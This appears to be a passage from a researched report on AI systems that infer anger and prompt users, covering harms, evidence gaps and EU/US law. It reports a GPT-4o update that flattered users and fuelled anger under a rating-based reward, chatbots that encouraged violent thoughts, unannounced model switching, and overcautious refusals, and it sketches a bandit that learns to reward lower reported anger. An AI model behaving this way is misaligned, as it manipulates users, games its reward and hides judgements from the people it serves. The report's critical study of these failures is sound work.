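If Ruth's first answer suggests a level between 15 and 55, the app can stop, because that whole range is below the threshold of 80. If her answer suggests a level between 55 and 95, the app has to continue. In two computer simulations of fatigue, this method classified people's states more accurately than a fixed set of questions did, while asking fewer. Simulated people don't get annoyed, so the results can't show whether real users would feel less burdened. The method also asks the most questions when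 someone is close to the threshold, so Ruth would get one question when she was calm and several when she was already irritated.

A newer system also chooses when to send questions. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) used answers from 79 students in the Netherlands, who had received 18 questions four times a day for two weeks in March 2020. Two simple statistical models propose which six questions to send next and how long to wait, from 30 minutes to 12 hours. A small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, then makes the final choice and generates an explanation for it.

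The language model did not improve the choice of questions or their timing. On 75 test cases, the questions it selected scored 0.832, compared with 0.852 for the statistical models alone, on a scale where 1 means a match with a reference set chosen with knowledge of the student's next answers. The timing scores were identical. One expert involved in the project preferred the hybrid's complete response to the original language model's in 15 of the 20 comparisons that had a clear winner, but explaining a question well doesn't make it less of an interruption. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test the system on users, and they included only moments when the student had answered the next questionnaire, so they could not tell whether the system would reduce missed replies.

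Under the designers' definition of good timing, a student whose depression or loneliness stays high gets another prompt after 30 minutes. That makes sense for tracking someone who may be getting worse, but if frequent questions make some depressed people feel worse, the people most likely to be hurt by the questions would get the most of them. Anger was one of the 18 questions, though the designers gave it no special priority.

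### How often researchers look for harm

An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the study caused it. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment in Depression* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) counted how often researchers reported such events in studies of people who monitored their mood for at least three months. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) did the same for mental health apps, and *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) did so for self-guided programmes for young people. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* describes a similar count of registered trials.

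| Source of the count | Studies | Studies that reported adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Astill Wright and colleagues, 2025 | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* | 171 | 55 (32%) |
| Munir and colleagues | 37 | 8 (22%) |
| *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* | 23 | 6 (26%) |

None of these counts is specific to EMIs or JITAIs. Guan's review of JITAIs for young people comes closest. It found at least one methodological concern in every study, and many studies did not report fully on the people who dropped out.

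The lack of reported harm in most mood-monitoring studies does not show that monitoring is safe. Of the 77 studies, 60 did not say whether any adverse events had occurred, although some of these did report whether mood had worsened. Only two stated that there had been no adverse events, and only three used a validated questionnaire to look for them.

A careful study can also miss harm because it has too few participants. If 60 people use an app and none gets worse, the true rate of harm could still be almost 5%. At that rate, a group of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including no cases.

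Among studies that reported possible harms, Astill Wright and colleagues estimated that mood worsened in 2% of participants, 4% felt burdened or stressed, and 5% harmed themselves. The reviewers could not tell whether monitoring caused these harms, since people with depression or bipolar disorder often get worse anyway. The self-harm estimate is especially weak because its published confidence interval runs from −2% to 10%, and a rate can't be negative. The rates could be too high if researchers mostly reported harm when they had seen some. They could also be too low because the studies used the number of dropouts to report adverse events, which misses people who felt worse but stayed.

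Dropout can hide harm in other studies too. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which one treated participant, or 3%, got significantly worse. When the researchers counted missing participants as having got worse, the figure rose to 12%. In another trial, nobody who completed the study got significantly worse, but four people were missing, all from the treatment group. They may have left because they felt better or lost interest, but the results don't show why.

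Missing data on harms can affect large trials as well. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* had follow-up data on adverse events for only 40% of the 523 people in the app group and 59% of the 522 controls. Among those followed up, depression had worsened in 9% of the app group and 10% of the controls. These similar rates don't rule out harm, because if depression had worsened in 20% of the missing app users, the rate for the whole app group would be about 16%.

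### How an average can hide harm

Even with complete data, an average improvement can conceal people who got worse. Suppose 100 people use an app. Depression scores fall by 3 points in 80 of them, stay the same in 15, and rise by 10 points in five. The average change is

(80 × −3 + 15 × 0 + 5 × 10) / 100 = −1.9 points

Five people became much more depressed, even though the average change was better than the pooled effect of EMIs and JITAIs, which is equivalent to a 1.2-point benefit on a typical depression questionnaire.

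Researchers can look for harm by reporting how many people got worse in each group. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, 6.7% of app users deteriorated, which was not significantly different from the rate in control groups. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled data from 3,805 people in trials of online therapy, which is longer and more structured than an EMI. It found clinically significant deterioration in 5.8% of those who got the therapy and 9.1% of controls. These results are good evidence against widespread harm from such programmes.

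A programme can lower the overall rate of deterioration and still harm a minority. Suppose 91 of 1,000 people would get worse without treatment. If the programme prevented 50 of those cases but made 17 other people worse, 58 people would deteriorate, and the rate would fall from 9.1% to 5.8% despite the harm to those 17. To find them, researchers would need to decide in advance who might be vulnerable, such as people who brood a lot, and compare deterioration rates with and without the programme within that group.

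### People at greater risk and reliance on prompts

Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that monitoring might be most harmful to people whose only way of coping with depression is to suppress their symptoms. They also mention people with paranoia and people whose partners have monitored them as a form of control. These are reasonable guesses about whom to study, but the trials in their review did not test them.

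The evidence on trauma and self-harm is limited. Some of the traumatised adults in the Melbourne anger study found the questions helpful, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear whether the questions made others worse. Guan describes a suicide-prevention trial in which a JITAI made no significant difference to suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts. The results tended towards a benefit, but suicide attempts are so rare that a trial can easily be too small to detect a change in them.

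Anger rarely appears in these records. One trial in the review of programmes for children and adolescents recorded anger or tantrums in 5.6% of the treatment group and 1.8% of controls. Overall rates of adverse events were almost the same in the two groups, so the difference may well be due to chance. The programme wasn't an anger app, but a trial of anger prompts would need to count the same outcome.

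Heavy use may itself be a risk. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, one participant went through all the modules of an online grief programme in quick succession, against the researchers' advice, and became more distressed for a time. The distress eased after a psychotherapist telephoned. The researchers knew about the case because they were monitoring for harm. An app that recorded only completed exercises would have shown high engagement and missed the distress.

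Reliance on prompts is harder to judge. Some people with bipolar disorder said that daily monitoring became compulsive and hard to stop. In the AI4U interviews, one young person took breaks because the app "prescribed" them. This helped at the time, but it is unclear what happened once the app was gone. Ruth might likewise come to depend on the phone's prompts to know when she needs to calm down, or she might learn to recognise her anger sooner and stop needing the app. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the prompts from a random half of users after a few months and checking whether those people managed their anger better or worse than before they first used the app.

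## What can go wrong when a system acts on its own guess about anger?

A system can misread Ruth's feelings, or read them correctly and still respond badly. Harm usually takes several steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others. A few have happened to real users, researchers have produced some in experiments, and the rest are only possibilities that critics have raised. Most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve chatbots that people chose to talk to. The evidence about cars comes mainly from simulators, and much of the evidence about workplaces comes from companies that sell or tried out the products.

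### Prompts that cause more anger

Suppose Ruth's watch wrongly registers a climb up the stairs as anger and prompts her to breathe. The interruption annoys her, the watch detects the annoyance, and it prompts her again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the measurement it acts on. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) raised the general concern that people's emotional reactions to an algorithm could create loops that lead it away from its intended purpose. Nobody seems to have documented the whole loop for anger, but there is some evidence for the separate steps.

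A prompt can be unwanted even when the system correctly detects stress. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), researchers tested a wearable on themselves and needed help on only half of the days when they had reported a stressful event. Rushing to catch a flight, for example, was stressful but didn't call for an exercise.

Unwanted prompts annoy people. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) names badly timed notifications as a main reason people get annoyed with such systems and lose interest in them. *Make yourself comfortable* (2025) describes a study of smartwatch prompts about heat and noise. In the second phase, a more sensitive trigger sent some participants more messages, and average annoyance was higher, although other things may also have changed between the phases.

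A prompt can also change how people interpret their own feelings. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people saw feedback based on their skin conductance. The system presented it as a sign of stress, as a sign of being alert and engaged, or without a label. The label influenced how people said they felt, and some trusted it over their own judgement. If the label "angry" works the same way, a false alarm could make someone somewhat angry.

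The closest real case involves a helpline rather than an exercise. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 adults in the United States who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. One of them became more distressed because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person never called and went to sleep after the conversation. The case shows that repeating a well-meant message can make someone feel worse, but it doesn't show that the person's frustration made the chatbot repeat the message more often. The person had also started the conversation and was in a real crisis. Most respondents had a better experience, and 42 of the 53 were satisfied.

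The number of extra prompts a loop produces depends on how long the annoyance lasts and how often the system checks. Suppose again that Ruth's true irritation is 76 and that random error pushes 31% of estimates above her app's threshold of 80. If an unwanted prompt adds 4 points to her irritation, 50% of estimates will exceed the threshold. Until the annoyance fades, each later check will produce an average of 0.19 more prompts than it would have otherwise.

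If the anger caused by an unwanted prompt fades within an hour, an app that asks every two hours will never detect it. A watch that checks every ten minutes will check six times in that hour, and 6 × 0.19 is about 1.15. Each unwanted prompt would then lead to more than one further prompt, and the watch could keep prompting Ruth until it reached a daily limit or she took it off. These numbers are invented, and her anger about the email would usually fade over the same hour, which would weaken the loop.

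### Rewarding lower reports instead of less anger

A system that learns which prompts lower reported anger can succeed by that measure without making anyone less angry. Ruth knows that any answer above 80 brings up an exercise, so on a busy day she might drag the slider to 78. She might stop opening her colleague's emails, including the ones she needs for work. Or she might hide her anger and tell the app she is fine, although in Gross's experiments hiding a negative emotion did not relieve it. The algorithm could encourage all of this without being designed to, because it would repeat whichever prompts tended to come before lower numbers.

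Missing replies cause a similar problem. Suppose an app sends a prompt to 100 angry people and asks them half an hour later how they feel. Sixty reply, and each of them is one point calmer. The other 40 found the prompt so irritating that they ignore the question, and each of them is one point angrier. The app sees only the replies and records an average gain of 1.0. The true average is

(60 × 1 + 40 × −1) / 100 = 0.2

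If the silent people were 1.5 points angrier instead, the true average would be zero, and the app would still record 1.0.

The error gets worse when an algorithm uses such figures to choose between prompts. Suppose a gentler message helps each respondent by only 0.6 points but annoys nobody.

| Prompt | People who reply | Their average gain | People who stay silent | Their average gain | Recorded gain | True gain |
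|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60 | 1.0 | 40 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gentle | 90 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The gentle message does more than twice as much good as the blunt one, but a contextual bandit trained on the replies would learn to send the blunt one, because the angriest people who receive it stop replying and drop out of the data.

No published study shows an anger app learning in this way, but a faulty reward has affected a widely used chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

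OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement) and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

In this failure the model stirred up anger, whereas an anger app might teach people to hide it. In both cases, though, the designers would be using people's immediate reactions to measure whether they had helped. OpenAI's explanation is an early self-assessment, and it can't show how much of the problem was due to the ratings alone.

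People may give a thumbs-up to agreement that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 US adults who had mental health problems in the past year, by their own report, and had turned to a chatbot for support. About 74% had experienced sycophancy, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behavior in the survey. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, they rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations at 4.46 and emotional warmth at 3.99. Different people had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison is only suggestive.

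### When anger is justified

An app that makes Ruth less angry may still have the wrong goal. The email blamed her unfairly in front of her manager. If she takes deep breaths, feels better and lets the matter drop, her manager will still believe she caused the late payment.

Many philosophers have defended anger of this kind. Aristotle thought people who fail to get angry at the right things are at fault, as are people who get angry too easily. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. Telling victims to calm down for their own benefit can add a second unfairness, because they have to choose between responding appropriately and protecting their interests.

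The psychological defence of anger is that it gives people information and energy. It draws Ruth's attention to the false accusation and makes her more willing to confront the person responsible. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that systems which respond to emotion therefore interfere with how people think and what they value. They worry about "affective self-alienation", in which a system gradually reshapes a person's feelings until they no longer reflect that person's own judgements. After a year of breathing exercises, Ruth might stop noticing when colleagues treat her badly. Because emotions help determine what people notice, she might also fail to see that she had changed.

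Ifländer and colleagues argue for this possibility but don't test it. Friends and therapists also change how people feel, often when asked to, so the change isn't harmful in itself. It matters whether Ruth would approve of the change if she understood it, and whether she or somebody else chose the goal.

The case for reducing anger is also strong. Seneca thought anger overpowers judgement and recommended delay as the best remedy. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues that anger usually includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, though that suffering would not undo the wrong. She makes an exception for anger that turns at once to preventing the same thing from happening again.

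Anger also harms people besides the one who feels it. Ruth's colleague might deserve a correction but not a page of abuse, and other angry people shout at their children or hit their partners. An app that helped them pause would benefit their families even if some of their anger was justified.

Encouraging people's anger can hurt them. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which people who used sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots often failed to discourage these thoughts and sometimes encouraged them. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The logs don't show how common such replies are among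 ordinary users.

The arguments for and against anger conflict less when whether the anger is justified and whether acting on it would do harm are treated as separate questions. Ruth's anger is justified, but the reply she wants to send would probably hurt her as well as her colleague. She would do best to wait an hour and then correct the record. If she had misread the email, she might only need to calm down and read it again.

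An app can't use a pulse or a number on a slider to tell these cases apart, because neither contains any information about the email. Ifländer and colleagues object that common methods of detecting emotion ignore what the emotion is directed at. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books asks whether a device could tell righteous indignation from irritability caused by hunger. A language model could do better if it read the email, but Ruth would have to give the app access to her work correspondence, and the email might not show who had really delayed the payment.

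Rewarding a system for short-term results makes it more likely to choose the wrong target. Suppose a breathing exercise lowers Ruth's irritation by 10 points within the hour, while correcting the record raises it by 5 because she has to go back over the accusation. Correcting the record also prevents three angry afternoons later in the month, but an app that learns only from her next irritation rating will learn to recommend the breathing exercise.

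### When the employer chooses the goal

The choice of target becomes a conflict of interest if Ruth's employer pays for the app. Ruth wants her manager to know the truth. The company may also want that, but it has other reasons to keep her calm, because a calm employee processes more claims, complains less and is less likely to resign. If the app calms her and she decides not to complain, the company can count that as a success, even though the colleague can then blame her again next month.

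Call centres are the clearest real example. In October 2023, Cisco described a system that detects situations likely to lead to burnout, automatically gives the worker a break and plays a 60-second relaxation video. Cisco said the next customer would also benefit, by getting a recharged agent. On its sales page for the video service, *Thrive for Webex Contact Center*, Thrive Global says that one financial company saw a fourfold improvement in enquiry handling time within 60 days, along with better customer satisfaction. It describes no comparison group and gives no figures for the workers' health.

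The bank First Horizon tried the system with a montage of family photos and the worker's favorite songs. Mitchell (2024) reports in *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for “Bleak” Tactic* that people on social media called the idea "grim", and one pointed out that family can be the source of the stress. The bank had earlier reported "double-digit" reductions in burnout cases. After the criticism, it said the initiatives had not been rolled out to its contact centre teams, so it is unclear how many workers saw the photos.

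Mitchell also reports Cisco's claim that companies testing the system saw stress reports fall by 13 to 15%. The workers may have become less stressed, or just less willing to say so if they knew their employer could see the reports. TechSpot described the bank's aim as keeping workers who deal with abusive customers from quitting. A minute away from the phone could be welcome after an abusive call, so the interests of worker and employer partly overlap. But the next caller may be just as abusive, and the employer could instead hire more people or let workers end such calls. These measures cost more than a short video, and a stress detector won't recommend them unless someone adds them to its options.

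The conflict of interest here is real, but the harm is unproven. Nobody has shown that workers who used these videos complained less about conditions that deserved a complaint.

### Driving and quarrels

A prompt that is harmless at a desk can be dangerous in a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who looks at a message for two seconds travels about 56 metres. *Road Rage Reasoning with Vision-language Models (VLMs)* (2025) notes that current techniques mostly detect road rage after it has begun. A prompt triggered by such detection would therefore tend to arrive when an angry driver needs to concentrate on the traffic.

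*Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) tested unrequested responses in a driving simulator with 60 BMW employees. Thirty recalled an event that had made them angry, and the other 30 recalled a sad one. They retold the story aloud for five minutes at the start of each of five drives. One drive had no intervention, and in each of the other four the car either showed an emotion on its screen, changed the interior lighting, suggested the radio in a neutral voice, or expressed sympathy before suggesting music.

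The screen showed angry drivers an angry face. People ranked it last, and 26 of the 60 found it disturbing or stressful. Drivers kept to their lane less steadily with the blue lighting, which designers had chosen to calm them, than with no intervention. Among angry drivers, the typical deviation reached 23 centimetres, close to the 25 that Braun and colleagues cite as the threshold for unsafe driving, so the light may have made them more dangerous.

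People liked the sympathetic voice slightly more than the other options, and their negative emotions tended to fall most with it, although the advantage was not statistically significant. But it gave them more to listen to and did not improve their driving. Some participants found both voices patronising. The researchers always induced the emotion themselves, so the experiment tested the response to anger but not what happens when a car wrongly tells a calm driver that they are angry.

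Other simulator studies are more encouraging. In *The effects of social interactions with in-vehicle agents* (2015), two speaking software agents reduced anger and improved driving among 60 students. In *Emotion-Aware In-Car Feedback*, Mwaita, Bhaumik and colleagues also report that 21 people had positive experiences with feedback on their emotions. Speech may be safer than anything drivers have to look at. The prototype in *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026) warns about road hazards first and then offers emotional support. That order makes sense because emotional support can wait a minute when a driver may have only a second to brake.

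A prompt that arrives during a quarrel can also be used against the person who receives it. Suppose Ruth is arguing with her partner and he sees the message "You seem angry. Take a breath." on her phone. He can treat it as proof that she is being unreasonable. If he already monitors or controls her, he may demand to see what else the app has recorded, or punish her for having it. No study has tested this with an anger app, but the setting is realistic. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents had turned to a chatbot because of a distressing event in a relationship. One had no support except the boyfriend she was having problems with.

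Even friendly company can make a prompt unwelcome. One student in Sahu and colleagues' study said he would do a neck exercise when studying alone but would probably refuse in a library or a group out of embarrassment. A phone can detect that Ruth is at home more easily than it can detect who is in the room or predict how they will react.

### Involving a manager, a helpline or the police

When a system escalates, it refers its inference to someone else, who may then act on it. The harm from a false alarm grows with that person's power. Ruth can dismiss an unnecessary breathing exercise, but she would have to attend a meeting with her manager, who might take her off difficult claims. Police officers might come to her door expecting violence.

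Helplines are the mildest of these options, and they are valuable to people who use them. But no respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting one after talking to the chatbot. Repeated referrals can also feel like rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who found scripted crisis messages unsettling and felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". If Ruth wrote that she could strangle her colleague and the app replied with a crisis number, she might think it had misunderstood her.

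Varadarajan and colleagues found that people at greater risk of suicide were less keen on escalation. They asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, then scored how much each person preferred escalation (crisis resources or a handover) to continued conversation. The average score was 1.30 for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 for people who had had such thoughts, and 0.07 for people with at least two signs of serious risk. Participants were most clearly divided over immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

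Some of this reluctance has practical causes. About 21% of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she had to go into hospital. These results concern suicide, but if the same pattern holds for anger, people with the most dangerous feelings may be the first to hide them from a system that reports to others.

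OpenAI already refers some threats to the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff review it in context, and the company notifies law enforcement if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The criteria are flexible, so a user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time for the company to make a referral. This lets reviewers act on a vague but serious threat, but it also makes it easier to mistake rage or dark humor for a plan. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can miss intent and nuance, which is why people check the flags.

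Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI first mentioned police referrals in 2025. OpenAI's 2026 account doesn't include how many flags reviewers dismiss or how many referrals turn out to be mistaken, so outsiders can't judge how well the checks work. But a company that never reported a credible threat could also do terrible harm. Avoiding both harms depends largely on whether reviewers can recognise the few dangerous cases among the many more angry people who will never hurt anyone.

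### Revealing an inferred emotion

A guess that Ruth is angry is sensitive even if it is wrong. Suppose her manager sees a chart that records her as angry 14 times last month. If the watch was right, he has learned something private. If the readings came from stairs and coffee, he may still pass her over for a job that involves difficult customers. A false record can be harder to deal with than a true one, because Ruth can't prove that she was calm at 3 pm on the 12th.

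Deleting the data doesn't fully solve this problem. According to PC Gamer, Cisco says its call-centre system does not retain information about stress. But if the system takes a worker off the phones for a relaxation video, anyone who notices the break can guess the reason. Ruth's prompt likewise revealed the system's guess when her phone lit up in front of her partner.

Some systems are designed to share an inference with another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name someone to receive an alert about possible self-harm. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff review the case before sending an alert. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI admits that an alert may not always reflect what the user is experiencing.

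A month before the feature's launch, the OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) classed the plan as a hazard, which means it could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so. It mentioned false alerts, privacy and the possible benefits. The feature is optional and doesn't cover anger. If an employer copied it for anger and made the manager everyone's contact, employees would lose the choice that makes the feature defensible.

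A system can also act on an inference without telling the person concerned. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a feature that could move a ChatGPT conversation to a different model when it touched on emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that users would otherwise have little sign of the switch. It also reported that some users later complained about blocked content and overcautious reactions to neutral statements. These complaints show why secrecy is a problem, because users who don't know that a system has judged their feelings can't correct it. They don't show how often the system misjudged people.

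People who do know may start to police themselves. Ifländer and colleagues expect this especially in groups whose emotions are often misread by these systems, because their members may hold back feelings that a system is likely to label as anger. Employees also face difficulty in disputing a label. If Ruth angrily tells her manager that the chart is wrong, he may take her anger as evidence that it was right.

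## Which laws and design choices limit the risk?

In the European Union, employers may not use AI to infer from a worker's face, voice or pulse that the worker is angry. Ruth's manager therefore couldn't lawfully use a company watch to chart which afternoons she was angry. But the ban doesn't cover answers she gives on a slider, and looser rules apply to a watch she buys herself. Where the law allows a prompt, designers still have to work out when it is likely to do more good than harm.

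### What the EU bans at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems for inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives two main reasons for the ban: emotion recognition is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students have little power over those who would use it on them. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment.

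The Commission applies the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technically processing a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's examples include faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and the way someone types, so a pulse reading from Ruth's watch would count.

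A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers' anger, for example to help employees cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion recognition for personal training, provided the results never reach HR and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The ban would probably cover a system like Cisco's, which gives stressed workers a break, if it inferred stress from voices, but not if it used only the number and length of calls. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for workers who agree, so an employer can't avoid the ban by making an emotion-tracking watch optional.

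The Commission limits the medical exception to therapeutic uses of medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring or systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, such as severe stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work and may not use the data for anything else. Ruth processes insurance claims, so neither exception would help her employer.

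A lorry driver is a harder case because the cab is a workplace and an angry driver can kill someone. Detecting fatigue is allowed, since the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Detecting anger from the driver's pulse would be allowed only under the safety exception. An employer could argue that the system protects lives, but so many false alarms would make it hard to show that the system was necessary.

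The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't distinguish mood from emotion, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool for transcribing meetings. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly enough to include an "angry attitude", so relabelling anger detection as mood tracking would be risky.

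### Sliders and emails

The ban almost certainly doesn't cover systems that rely only on self-report. The Commission's guidelines don't mention self-report, but they exclude systems that infer emotions without biometric data, and a number that Ruth chooses on a slider isn't biometric. Her app may not count as an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as "above 80, show the exercise". A contextual bandit that learned from her answers would be AI, but it still wouldn't use biometric data.

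An AI system that infers anger from the way Ruth types an email uses biometric data, but one that infers it from what she wrote doesn't. The ban therefore doesn't cover analysis of her text, which may reveal much more about her than her pulse does. If her employer used the results to evaluate her or to take difficult claims away from her, the Act's separate high-risk rules for employment would probably apply.

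Data protection law covers all of these systems. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in people's voices. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, and stressed the vulnerable position of employees. An employer would also need a legal basis to collect slider answers. Consent would be a weak basis, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

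### Rules for emotion recognition elsewhere

Outside work and education, the Act allows most emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft guidelines from 2026 class smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that having a clinician review a system's output doesn't change its classification, because high-risk systems need human oversight anyway.

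These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed several dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education in force.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
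| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A watch model already on sale before the high-risk duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This weakens the protection, because the first emotion-sensing watches may also be the least accurate. The exemption doesn't apply to banned uses.

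The duty to inform people already applies. The European Commission says that organisations using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. This would rule out monitoring Ruth secretly, but Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, points out that telling people doesn't make a banned use legal. Telling her also doesn't make the inference more accurate.

### When an app becomes a medical device

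In the EU and the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A breathing exercise is a wellbeing product if it is sold to make the working day calmer, but a treatment if it is sold to reduce outbursts in people with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease, but not software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Medical software usually falls into class IIa or higher if clinicians or patients use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and an independent body must assess software in those classes before it goes on sale. AI systems in those classes are also high-risk under the AI Act.

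US regulation also depends on whether the software is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software from medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under its general wellness policy, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also doesn't apply those rules to low-risk products for relaxation or stress management. It generally doesn't enforce them against simple apps that help people with a diagnosed condition practise coping skills. Ruth's app would probably not need FDA review, but an app that claimed to treat intermittent explosive disorder, a diagnosis involving repeated outbursts of anger, probably would.

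A company can avoid medical device rules by calling its product a wellness app. In a European workplace, the same label would make an app that reads a pulse harder to justify, because the European Commission doesn't accept general wellbeing as a medical reason for emotion recognition.

### State laws on AI therapy in the US

The US has no federal ban like the EU's, but several states have passed laws on AI in mental health care. In August 2025, Illinois passed the strictest of these for anger detection. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, and they may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect emotions or mental states. They may use AI for administrative work, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

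Nevada's law, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care and from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah's milder law from the same year allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts companies from selling what users tell them. A fixed breathing exercise is not a chatbot, so Utah's rules would not apply to the simplest version of Ruth's app.

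The reach of these laws depends heavily on whether a product offers therapy. They would stop a therapist in Illinois from using a watch to detect Ruth's anger, but they probably wouldn't stop her employer from using the same watch for "wellness".

### Ruth's app under these rules

According to the Commission, people may choose to use a language-learning app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use one. By the same reasoning, Ruth could probably wear her own watch at her desk, as long as her employer was not involved.

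| System | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Slider app that Ruth installs | Outside the emotion recognition rules, but data protection law applies | Probably a wellness product |
| Slider app from her employer | Outside the ban, but consent is a weak legal basis | Probably a wellness product |
| Her own watch, which infers anger from her pulse | Probably allowed; high-risk duties begin in December 2027 | Probably a wellness product |
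| The same watch from her employer | Banned | No equivalent federal ban |
| App that claims to treat an anger disorder | Medical device | Medical device |
| Watch with which her therapist detects anger | High-risk, and a medical device if meant for diagnosis or treatment | Illinois bans this use by licensed therapists |

The AI Act lets EU countries pass laws that protect workers better, so some limits could be stricter in some countries than in others.

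### When a prompt is worth sending

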